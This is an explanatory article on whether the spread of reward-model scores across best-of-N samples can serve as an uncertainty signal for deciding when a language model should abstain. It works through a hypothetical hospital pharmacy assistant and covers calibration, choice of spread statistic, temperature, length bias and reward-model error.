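# The spread of reward-model scores in best-of-N sampling as a measure of language-model uncertainty, and its limits in safety-critical use

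## Best-of-N sampling, reward models and what "uncertainty" means here

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that represents the answer's quality or correctness. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, where a language model often gets the same problem right on some attempts and wrong on others.

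Suppose that a hospital pharmacy has an assistant of this kind. It draws four answers to a question about a dose, and the reward model scores them 2.1, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.7. The assistant returns the answer that scored 2.1, and it would do so even if all four were wrong, because some answer always ranks first. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the best answer is good enough to release or whether the system should abstain and hand the case to a pharmacist. The score spread, or how far apart the N scores lie, is an appealing signal for this because the system has already computed the scores, so measuring their spread takes almost no extra computation. The hope is that the spread shows how sure the model is, but "sure" can mean several things that are easy to mix up.

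Language models do not reliably abstain on their own. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest effort setting. The firm's page for the underlying test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals to guess. Astra therefore gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not 59% of all questions. It also had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, so knowing more does not by itself prevent wrong guesses. The rate was much lower for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%).

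### Drawing, scoring and choosing

In best-of-N sampling, as *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a language model writes N complete answers to a query q. It samples each answer separately, and the answers differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. A reward model then computes a score rᵢ for the query together with answer i, and the system returns the answer with the largest rᵢ.

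A common alternative is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer and needs no reward model. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, point out that voting works only where a program can directly compare answers, such as numbers. Voting therefore does not help when the output is, for example, a letter to a patient.

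Best-of-N succeeds if at least one of the N answers is correct and the reward model gives a correct one the highest score. If a single attempt is right with probability p, at least one of N attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 94% for p = 0.3 and N = 8.

### What a reward score stands for

That depends on what the developers trained the model to predict. One common kind of reward model learns from preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training turns these comparisons into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking items from paired comparisons:

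P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. It does this by minimising −log sigmoid(r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected one), averaged over all pairs. In the pharmacy example, the top two answers differ by 0.2, which gives a 55% chance that a person would prefer the first to the second. The first and last differ by 2.8, which gives a 94% chance that a person would prefer the first.

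This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves every probability unchanged, so training on pairs does not fix the level of the scores, and the level can drift from one prompt to the next. A score of 2.1 on a dosing question need not mean the same as 2.1 on a tax question. This favours using the spread, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change it. However, the probability describes which answer people would prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer. If all four doses are wrong and the first answer explains its dose most clearly, 94% may still be an accurate forecast of what people would choose.

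A verifier learns from single answers, each labelled correct or wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) built one on a small scale. They had the language model Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and labelled the 8,000 answers by matching them against reference answers. They then trained an add-on to the same model to predict the label from the question and answer alone. The sigmoid of such a model's output estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Terven and colleagues fitted a correction to this estimate on 500 further questions before using it.

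Process reward models score each step of a solution as well as its end. Their training labels come from human annotators or from a simulation, which cuts the solution off after some step, has the language model finish it many times, and counts how often the ending is right. According to Kang and colleagues, systems usually score a whole solution by its lowest step score, which emphasizes mistakes.

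Park and colleagues interpret a step score as an estimate of the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a correct final answer. That probability depends on which language model continues the solution, but the reward model has no information about this. They compared the scores of two process reward models with success rates measured by simulation and found that both models tended to overestimate the probability of success. The overestimates were largest for weaker language models and for competition problems harder than those the reward models were trained on.

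### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which people often treat as simple opposites. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the question x and is the dispersion of the answers the language model might give. Confidence, C(x, s), depends on both the question and a particular answer s. In their bell-curve example, the variance measures uncertainty, while confidence in a value is higher when it lies fewer standard deviations from the mean.

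By this definition, the score spread is a measure of uncertainty, with one value for all N answers, and an answer's reward score is a measure of confidence. A release decision concerns a single answer, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, confidence measures predicted whether a given answer was correct better than uncertainty measures did. Those experiments used the similarity between answers, not reward scores, but they give a reason to be careful about basing release decisions on the spread.

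Answers can also differ for reasons other than ignorance. A model asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could correctly say 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. Uncertainty that lies in the question or the data is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives vague prompts as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and subjects that are rare in the training data as a source of epistemic uncertainty. More training can reduce only the epistemic part. If a question to the pharmacy's assistant leaves out the patient's weight, the assistant should ask for it, because a better model would not help.

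The discussion so far concerns the language model, but the scores come from a second model, the reward model, which has its own training data and gaps. Kang and colleagues list among its known weaknesses unreliable scores under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in training. The four pharmacy scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.7 could arise in different ways. Perhaps the answers name four different doses, and the reward model has learned enough pharmacology to tell them apart. Or perhaps all four name the same dose in different words, and the reward model, which has seen little pharmacology, is reacting to the tone. The language model is uncertain about the dose only in the first case, but the scores are the same in both.

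Separating these cases requires information beyond the scores. Answer agreement, the share of the N answers that have the same meaning, is evidence about the language model's uncertainty. Reward-model disagreement, how much several reward models differ in scoring the same answer, is evidence about uncertainty in the reward model.

### Ranking and calibration

A signal can be good in two largely unrelated ways. The first is discrimination, which is how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter.

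Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the answers given 80%, about 80% are correct. Two measures are in common use. For M answers with stated probabilities pᵢ, and with yᵢ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is the mean squared error:

Brier = (1/M) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares averages within each bin b:

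ECE = Σ (n(b)/M) × |conf(b) − acc(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in the bin, conf(b) their average stated probability and acc(b) the share of them that are correct. Lower is better for both measures. Five invented answers show how far ranking and calibration can come apart:

| Answer | Stated probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | yes |
| B | 0.97 | yes |
| C | 0.95 | no |
| D | 0.93 | no |
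| E | 0.91 | no |

Both correct answers rank above all the wrong ones, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the average stated probability is 0.95, and only 40% of the answers are correct. All five answers fall into the top bin, so the ECE is 0.55. The Brier score is 0.52. If every number in the middle column were 0.40 instead, the ECE would drop to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 because the signal would no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones.

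Park and colleagues warn that a predictor that always returns the average accuracy gets a perfect ECE. It is harder to get a good Brier score this way. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) classes the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. But Terven and colleagues note that it reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration.

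An AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct and all ten score 1, while only one answer to the second is correct and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. Best-of-N with this signal would choose at random. The signal is still rather good for deciding whether to release an answer, since a system that answered the first question and abstained on the second would be right nine times in ten. The score spread also has only one value per question, so it cannot help to pick an answer and can only be useful for deciding whether to release one.

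A well-calibrated confidence score can still be poor at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, compared several ways of getting a language model to rate its own answers. The method with the lowest calibration error (0.005 after rescaling) had the model rate each answer 0 or 1, but it rated a correct answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question only 52.2% of the time. Using the probability that the model assigned to "1" as the score had a larger calibration error, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of such pairs correctly.

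Zhou and colleagues found that, in all five models they tested, certainty in the model's word-by-word probabilities separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. Neither study used reward scores. A preference-trained reward model may well be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than easy questions from hard ones, because its training only compares answers to the same prompt.

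### Choosing needs an order, releasing needs a probability

Best-of-N itself does not need calibrated scores because, as Park and colleagues point out, only their relative order matters. Doubling the four pharmacy scores, or taking their exponentials, would still leave the first answer with the highest score.

Deciding whether to release an answer is different because a wrong answer carries a penalty. Terven and colleagues use a rule with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer is correct with probability p, releasing it earns p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ on average, so the system should answer only when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85, one mistake cancels the gain from about 5.7 correct answers. Neither a reward score of 2.1 nor a spread of 1.3 can be used as p, because p is a probability and cannot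 exceed 1.

A developer could also use a cut-off on the raw score. In the table of five answers, a cut-off of 0.96 releases only the two correct ones. But finding that cut-off requires answers whose correctness somebody has already checked. If the developer uses those answers to measure how often answers above the cut-off are correct, they have calibrated the signal at that one point on its scale.

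Calibration alone is not enough either, because a calibrated signal that is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones makes the system discard good answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average it reports from the literature. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the system had to discard 52% of its correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

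Terven and colleagues' verifier shows that better discrimination between right and wrong answers can let a system answer more questions with a lower error rate. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's own calibrated estimate of the probability that its answer was true. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, averaged over two thresholds, the verifier raised coverage (the share of questions on which the system releases an answer) from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective error (the share of released answers that are wrong) from 23.0% to 14.5%. They then applied the verifier, with its calibration unchanged, to a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where it again beat the filter but scored lower than a system that never answers.

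## How to compute the spread of reward scores

The spread is simple to calculate, but keeping everything except the question constant takes more effort. This is necessary because the spread also depends on the language model, the reward model and how the system samples its answers.

1. Fix the language model, the reward model, the prompt template and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the language model picks each word.
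2. Draw N answers. Each has to start afresh from the prompt. If the model writes eight answers in a single reply, the earlier ones influence the later ones.
3. Score each answer together with the prompt.
4. Compute a statistic of the N scores, such as their standard deviation.
5. Record the statistic, the N scores themselves and the settings from step 1. With the raw scores on file, a developer can switch to another statistic later without paying for new answers.

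Scoring usually adds little noise. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescored answers with three reward models on a different type of chip and at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more. A correlation of 0.9996 still allows differences of about 3% of the scores' overall standard deviation, which could matter when the N scores are very close together, so the numerical precision should be recorded too.

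### Four statistics and two prompts

Suppose that the pharmacy assistant draws eight answers to each of two prompts and gets these invented scores:

- Prompt A: 2.1, 2.3, 2.2, 2.4, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.1
- Prompt B: 3.1, −0.4, 2.8, 0.2, −1.0, 2.9, 0.1, −0.9

Let r̄ be the mean of the N scores, and let r₍₁₎, r₍₂₎, …, r₍N₎ be the same scores sorted from highest to lowest. Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the scores. Then:

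Standard deviation = √( Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / (N − 1) )

Interquartile range = Q₃ − Q₁

Range = r₍₁₎ − r₍N₎

Top-two gap = r₍₁₎ − r₍₂₎

| Statistic | Prompt A | Prompt B | What it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 1.78 | Every score, and distant ones most, because it squares the deviations |
| Interquartile range | 0.2 | 3.35 | The middle half of the scores |
| Range | 0.4 | 4.1 | The single best and single worst answer |
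| Top-two gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | The two best answers |

The choice of measure matters when one answer is bad. If the answer to prompt A that scored 2.0 had broken off in mid-sentence and scored −1.0 instead, the standard deviation would rise from 0.13 to 1.15 and the range from 0.4 to 3.4, but the interquartile range and the top-two gap would not change. At small N, however, the interquartile range depends on how the quartiles are calculated, which varies across textbooks and software. The value of 3.35 for B comes from linear interpolation between neighbouring scores, while taking the medians of the lower four and upper four scores gives 3.5.

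By the first three statistics, B's spread is at least ten times A's, but the top-two gap is nearly the same for both prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means a 52% chance that a person would prefer the best answer to the runner-up, and a gap of 0.2 means a 55% chance, so both are close to even. B's range of 4.1 means a 98% chance that a person would prefer the best answer to the worst. A rule that flags large standard deviations would therefore flag only B, while one that flags small top-two gaps would flag both prompts. A developer should choose the statistic before looking at which answers were correct, because one of the four may look good by luck.

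### Why differences are better grounded than levels

Adding 10 to all four pharmacy scores left every preference probability unchanged. The same is true of adding to a reward model's scores r any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the added amount cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

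The training loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every training pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of any number of answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that such a shift also leaves accuracy on pairs and every best-of-N choice unchanged, so the usual tests do not detect it.

All four statistics depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. The range and the gaps are themselves differences. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses as half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers.

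In practice, score levels vary greatly between prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, drew 960 answers per prompt and found that the median score varied so widely across 100 prompts that one fixed score threshold would not work. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts, rather than between answers to the same prompt, accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores from six reward models, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings of the same answers. The undetermined offset cannot fully explain this, because three of the six models were trained on ratings of single answers, which do fix the level.

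Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured the cancellation more directly. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the ten scores for the better answer had an average variance of 4.71, while the difference between the scores for the better and worse answers had a variance of only 0.09. If the errors on the two answers had been independent, the difference would have varied more than a single score, so nearly all of the disagreement was a shift common to both answers. On chat prompts, much less of the disagreement cancelled. The variance was 4.22 for the better answer's score and 2.37 for the difference.

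The algebra applies only when both answers in each training pair respond to the same prompt, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require this. Pairs that span two prompts would link the score levels of those prompts. A verifier's score level is not arbitrary either, because the verifier is trained on labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

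A prompt's mean reward score can carry information about the quality of its answers, even if it is an imperfect measure. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average for its prompt, estimated from separate answers. For all six reward models, the answers selected the second time were worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. It therefore makes sense to record the mean score alongside the spread, even if the spread is the main signal.

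### Why two reward models give spreads in different units

Adding a constant to every reward score leaves the spread unchanged, but multiplying every score by a constant rescales it. If one reward model's scores are twice another's, best-of-N sampling selects the same answer with either model, yet the first model's standard deviations, ranges and gaps are twice as large. Razin and colleagues note that multiplying scores by c multiplies their variance by c².

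In theory, Bradley–Terry training fixes the unit of the scores, since a difference of 1 should mean a 73% chance of preference. Two reward models would then be comparable if both had learned these probabilities well. In practice, they differ in training data, training length and type of output. A model that predicts ratings from 0 to 4, for example, could not produce B's range of 4.1. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, treat the scale of the scores as arbitrary across reward models, language models and prompts. If they are right about prompts, spreads from a single reward model are only roughly comparable between questions, though comparing them is still more reliable than comparing score levels.

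Verifier scores are probabilities, which bunch up near 0 and 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the predicted chance of an error, but it adds the same amount to the spread as going from 0.50 to 0.51. Converting each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before computing the spread makes the first difference 0.70 and the second 0.04. In an experiment with a process reward model from the Qwen family, *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) found that the uncalibrated scores fell in the same narrow range for nearly all questions. A small spread from such a model may only reflect how little its scores vary in general.

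Two common ways of normalising the scores make the spread the same for every prompt. *DARC* (2026) puts several reward models on one scale by subtracting the prompt's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. This suits DARC's purpose of combining the models' scores for each answer. But with one score per answer, every prompt then has a standard deviation of exactly 1, so A and B become indistinguishable. Jacobson and colleagues replace each score with the probability that a fresh answer to the same prompt would score lower. For continuous scores, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so their true standard deviation is always about 0.29.

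A safer method is to divide each prompt's spread by one constant per reward model, such as its median standard deviation over a few hundred reference prompts. If that median were 0.65, prompt A would have a relative spread of 0.2 and prompt B one of 2.7. The constant also depends on the language model. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model's scores can have high variance for one language model's answers and low variance for another's, so a developer who replaces either model has to measure the constant again.

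### The number of answers

The range grows with N even when nothing about the question changes, because more draws give more chances of an extreme score. The top-two gap shrinks, because more answers crowd in near the top. The standard deviation stays at about the same size and becomes more precise. For normally distributed scores with a true standard deviation of σ, the expected values are:

| N | Range | Top-two gap | Relative error of the standard deviation |
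|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06σ | 0.73σ | 41% |
| 8 | 2.85σ | 0.57σ | 27% |
| 16 | 3.53σ | 0.48σ | 18% |
| 64 | 4.69σ | 0.38σ | 9% |

The last column uses the approximation 1 / √(2(N − 1)), so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. At N = 8, a 95% confidence interval for prompt A's true standard deviation runs from 0.09 to 0.27 if the scores are normally distributed. Eight answers are plenty to tell A from B, whose standard deviations differ by a factor of nearly 14, but they cannot reliably separate a prompt at 0.13 from one at 0.20. The top-two gap is even noisier. Its random variation between sets of draws is about as large as the gap itself, and increasing N hardly helps because the gap always depends on only two scores.

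A developer who moves from 4 answers to 16 should therefore expect ranges to rise by about 70%, and any cut-off set on the old ranges will flag too many prompts. The same problem arises within a single system if N varies by question. *BEACON*, a method by Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), draws at least three answers and updates the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the scores after each further one. It stops when another answer is unlikely to be worth the extra computation. On mathematics problems with one reward model, it drew 6.5 answers on average for the language model Qwen2.5-7B and 15.8 for the weaker LLaMA-3.2-3B. It tends to stop early when the scores vary little, so prompts with wide spreads get more answers, which widens their ranges further. Computing the spread from a fixed number of initial answers avoids this.

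### Temperature

A language model gives every candidate for the next word a raw score z and turns these scores into probabilities. Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, write the step, with temperature T, as:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When a model samples from two possible words whose raw scores (logits) differ by 2, it picks the one with the higher score 88% of the time at temperature T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 79% at T = 1.5. As T approaches zero, the N answers become identical and every measure of spread falls to zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

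*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's answers became less similar as the temperature rose, rapidly so above 1.0, where accuracy also dropped. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) drew 16 answers to each of 200 questions and found that the wrong answers became more varied at higher temperatures. Neither experiment measured the spread of reward scores. More varied answers should usually widen that spread, but the amount depends on the reward model, so a cut-off chosen at one temperature needs checking before use at another.

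There is no ideal temperature. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that when groups of answers are sampled for training, a low temperature makes the answers in a group very similar, and one set too high may leave only wrong answers. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that harder questions are less likely to share a temperature that works well. But using several temperatures for one question usually brought only modest gains over a single temperature tuned to the number of answers. Using a single temperature also prevents differences in temperature from adding to the spread of scores.

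### Duplicates and length

Answers from the same model often receive nearly equal reward scores. Manvi and colleagues count two answers as tied when their scores differ by less than a small margin, and report that about 40% of pairs from one model tie, with more ties on simple tasks. Coarse scoring adds more ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two Claude models rate each answer ten times with a single digit, then averaged the digits. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt, 27% received equal averages from one model and 36% from the other.

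The standard deviation should include duplicate answers, because their frequency is part of what it should measure. If seven identical answers score 2.0 and an eighth scores 0.0, the standard deviation is 0.71. Without the duplicates it is 1.41, because the two answers then count equally. Duplicates do distort the top-two gap, since two copies of the best answer make it zero. A more useful version is the winner's score minus the highest score among answers that differ from it in meaning. If the three highest-scoring answers to prompt B all named the same dose and the other five named different ones, this gap would be 3.1 − 0.2 = 2.9 instead of 0.2.

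Differences in length can widen the spread even when the answers are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known limitations of Bradley–Terry reward models. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points per 100 words, and the lengths of the answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 80 words. Length alone then produces a standard deviation of 0.4 in the scores, three times that of prompt A. A developer can estimate the effect of length by comparing score differences with length differences across many prompts, then subtract it from each score. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect separately for each prompt.

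### Skewed and two-peaked scores

A standard deviation describes scores best when they cluster around their mean. Prompt B's mean is 0.85, but no answer scored between 0.2 and 2.8. Three answers scored near 2.9 and five are scattered around −0.4, and the distance between these groups accounts for 94% of the variance. Prompt B's standard deviation of 1.78 could also come from a single wide cluster. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) reports score distributions that were mostly smooth but sometimes skewed or multi-peaked.

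Comparing how far the best and worst scores are from the median gives a quick check for skew. For prompt A, both are 0.2 away. For prompt B, the best score is 2.95 above the median and the worst is 1.15 below it. Kalayci and colleagues fit their model of the scores only to those above the median, because best-of-N depends on the upper end. Wan and colleagues replace an extremely low score with the mean so far. Both choices suit a system that only has to decide whether another draw might beat the current best. But replacing low scores would hide the rare answer that went badly wrong, so a developer who borrows that method should compute the spread from the unfiltered scores.

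## What a narrow or a wide spread can mean

People usually interpret a narrow spread of scores as a sign that the language model is certain, and a wide spread as a sign that it is uncertain. By this interpretation, the pharmacy assistant is certain about prompt A, where the standard deviation is 0.13, and uncertain about prompt B, where it is 1.78.

Variation in the meanings of sampled answers is a better sign of uncertainty than variation in their reward-model scores. One measure in Lin and colleagues' experiments counts the different meanings among the sampled answers, and more meanings suggest more uncertainty. For example, if a model is asked which city had Zeus as its patron god and replies "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth", it has given two meanings. A reward model, however, might score the two Olympia answers far apart because one is a full sentence,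 or give "Olympia" and "Corinth" the same score.

### Quality, error and covariance

Write each score as the answer's true quality plus the reward model's error:

rᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ

The variance of the scores for one prompt is then:

Var(r) = Var(q) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(q, e)

The usual reading treats all of Var(r) as Var(q). It ignores Var(e), which measures how much the error differs from answer to answer. It also ignores the covariance, which is negative if the reward model tends to underrate good answers and overrate bad ones. Suppose that two of four answers are correct, with a quality of 2, and the other two are wrong, with a quality of 0. (The standard deviations below divide by N, not N − 1, to keep the numbers round.)

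| Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers | Scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 3, 3, −1, −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The answers are equally good in every row, but the spread ranges from 0 to 2. The last row could occur if the wrong answers are longer and the reward model favours length. Adding the same error to all four scores would not change the spread.

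Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar decomposition in *Discretizing Reward Models* and note that the error is a fixed function of the prompt and answer, so it is not really random. Scoring the same text again reproduces the same error, which is why Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could get almost identical scores on a second run without those scores being right.

### Four explanations for prompt A

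Prompt A's eight scores lie between 2.0 and 2.4. Several situations could produce them:

- All eight answers give the correct dose.
- All eight are wrong, each in its own way.
- All eight give the same wrong dose.
- The answers differ in quality, but the reward model cannot tell them apart.

Consistently bad answers are common when a task is too hard for the language model. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model got 0.08% of its answers to school mathematics problems right when the prompt contained no worked examples. Many answers had the required format but repeated the question or contained fragments of web-page code. At that success rate, eight answers are all wrong with probability 0.9992⁸ = 0.994, so a checker that gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong would almost always produce a spread of zero. With three worked examples in the prompt, the success rate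 rose to 18.3%. The spread would then be wider even though the model was better at the task, because about 80% of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers.

The spread can also stay at zero no matter how many answers the model writes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which all 512 attempts by one model had the same result, including problems it solved every time and problems it never solved.

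Checking whether the answers agree helps narrow down the explanations for prompt A's narrow spread. If the eight answers name eight different doses, at most one can be right, so the narrow spread is no reason for confidence. If they all name the same dose, it may be correct, or the language model may be repeating one mistake. Scores and agreement can't show which, so someone has to compare the dose with a source outside both models, such as the hospital's list of approved doses.

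Reward models can also miss differences that matter. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, gave reward models one correct answer and three wrong ones per prompt, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, 14 of the 21 leading models picked the correct answer less than half the time. The best model overall scored 66% on these prompts and 78% on mathematics. These failures do not always produce a narrow spread, since a reward model can prefer a wrong answer by a wide margin. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) reports that some reward models fail to recognise high quality in complex reasoning and specialised technical material, which is a concern for a pharmacy.

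The developer can easily test for this by copying the winning answer to prompt A, changing the dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, and scoring the copy. If the copy still scores about 2.2, the reward model is not responding to the dose, and the narrow spread is no evidence of whether the doses are right. If the score drops to −1, the reward model can detect at least a tenfold error.

### Four explanations for prompt B

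The two groups of scores for prompt B, three near 2.9 and five around −0.4, could also arise in several ways.

| Cause of a wide spread | What it would mean for prompt B | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed correctness | The three high-scoring answers give the right dose and the other five do not | See whether the doses differ between the two groups, then look up the winning dose |
| One lucky or odd answer | A poor fit, because three answers score high | Leave out each answer in turn and recompute the spread |
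| Noisy scoring | All eight give the same dose, and the scores depend on wording | Reword one answer several times and score each version |
| An open question | All eight are acceptable, but three have a style that the reward model favours | Have a pharmacist judge whether the low-scoring answers are acceptable too |

When some sampled answers give the correct dose and others do not, a wide spread is rightly read as a sign that the language model is uncertain, since it does not reliably produce the correct dose. But the reward model may still have given the highest score to a correct answer, which the system would return. A rule that abstains whenever the spread is wide would then discard that correct answer.

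A single answer can also create most of the spread. In the earlier example, where one answer to prompt A broke off mid-sentence, leaving that answer out would cut the standard deviation from 1.15 to 0.11. For prompt B, the standard deviation stays between 1.65 and 1.90 whichever answer the developer leaves out. An isolated high score is harder to interpret. It may belong to the one attempt that solved a hard problem or to a strange answer that the reward model overrates, and the developer can tell which only by checking the answer.

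Noise can create a spread even when every answer is right. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studied graders that randomly mark a correct result as a failure with probability f. Among N correct results, the chance that the marks differ is:

P(spread above zero) = 1 − (1 − f)^N − f^N

For N = 8, the chance of at least one error is 34% at an error rate of 5% and 57% at 10%, if errors are independent. To measure the effect of chance in a simulated office, Sakib ran the same task under eight sets of random conditions, with eight attempts under each, and compared the variation between sets with the variation within them.

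Rewording a text can expose this noise, while scoring the same text again would reveal little of it. For reward models that judge robots, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps the recording of the robot fixed and changes only how the goal is phrased. Language answers can show the same problem, as in an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), where the equivalent correct answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" scored 7.719 and 7.469. If the scores for rewordings of one answer to prompt B had a standard deviation of 0.3, wording would account for about 3% of that prompt's variance. At 1.6, it would account for about 81%. Rewording cannot reveal a mistaken preference for certain content, which is one reason to compare several reward models.

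Open questions can have very wide spreads, even among correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a question with many right answers because the tournament has several events. One reward model, Skywork V1, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3, Juan Sebastián Cabal −15.4 and Robert Farah −19.3. All three were correct, and Cabal and Farah had won the men's doubles together. Jack Sock, who won no title there that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

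Even a reward model that always ranks better answers above worse ones can have this problem. Viswanathan and colleagues consider errors spread evenly between minus half and plus half of the score difference between a right and a wrong answer. Errors of this size never reverse a ranking, but the standard deviation of the scores is 0.29 of that difference when all answers are right, compared with 0.58 when half are wrong. With only eight answers, those two cases would be hard to tell apart reliably.

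Malik and colleagues test for such arbitrary preferences with questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". They check whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A developer could do the same with pharmacy questions that have several acceptable answers, to learn how wide a harmless spread can be.

### The same spread at 5% and 95%

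The usual reading fails even if the reward model makes no errors. Take a perfect verifier that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, and a language model that answers a question correctly with probability p. The mean score is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of the squared scores is also p, so:

Var(r) = E[r²] − (E[r])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), is the same for p and 1 − p. It is 0.22 both for a question that the model gets right 5% of the time and for one that it gets right 95% of the time. Its maximum is 0.5, at p = 0.5.

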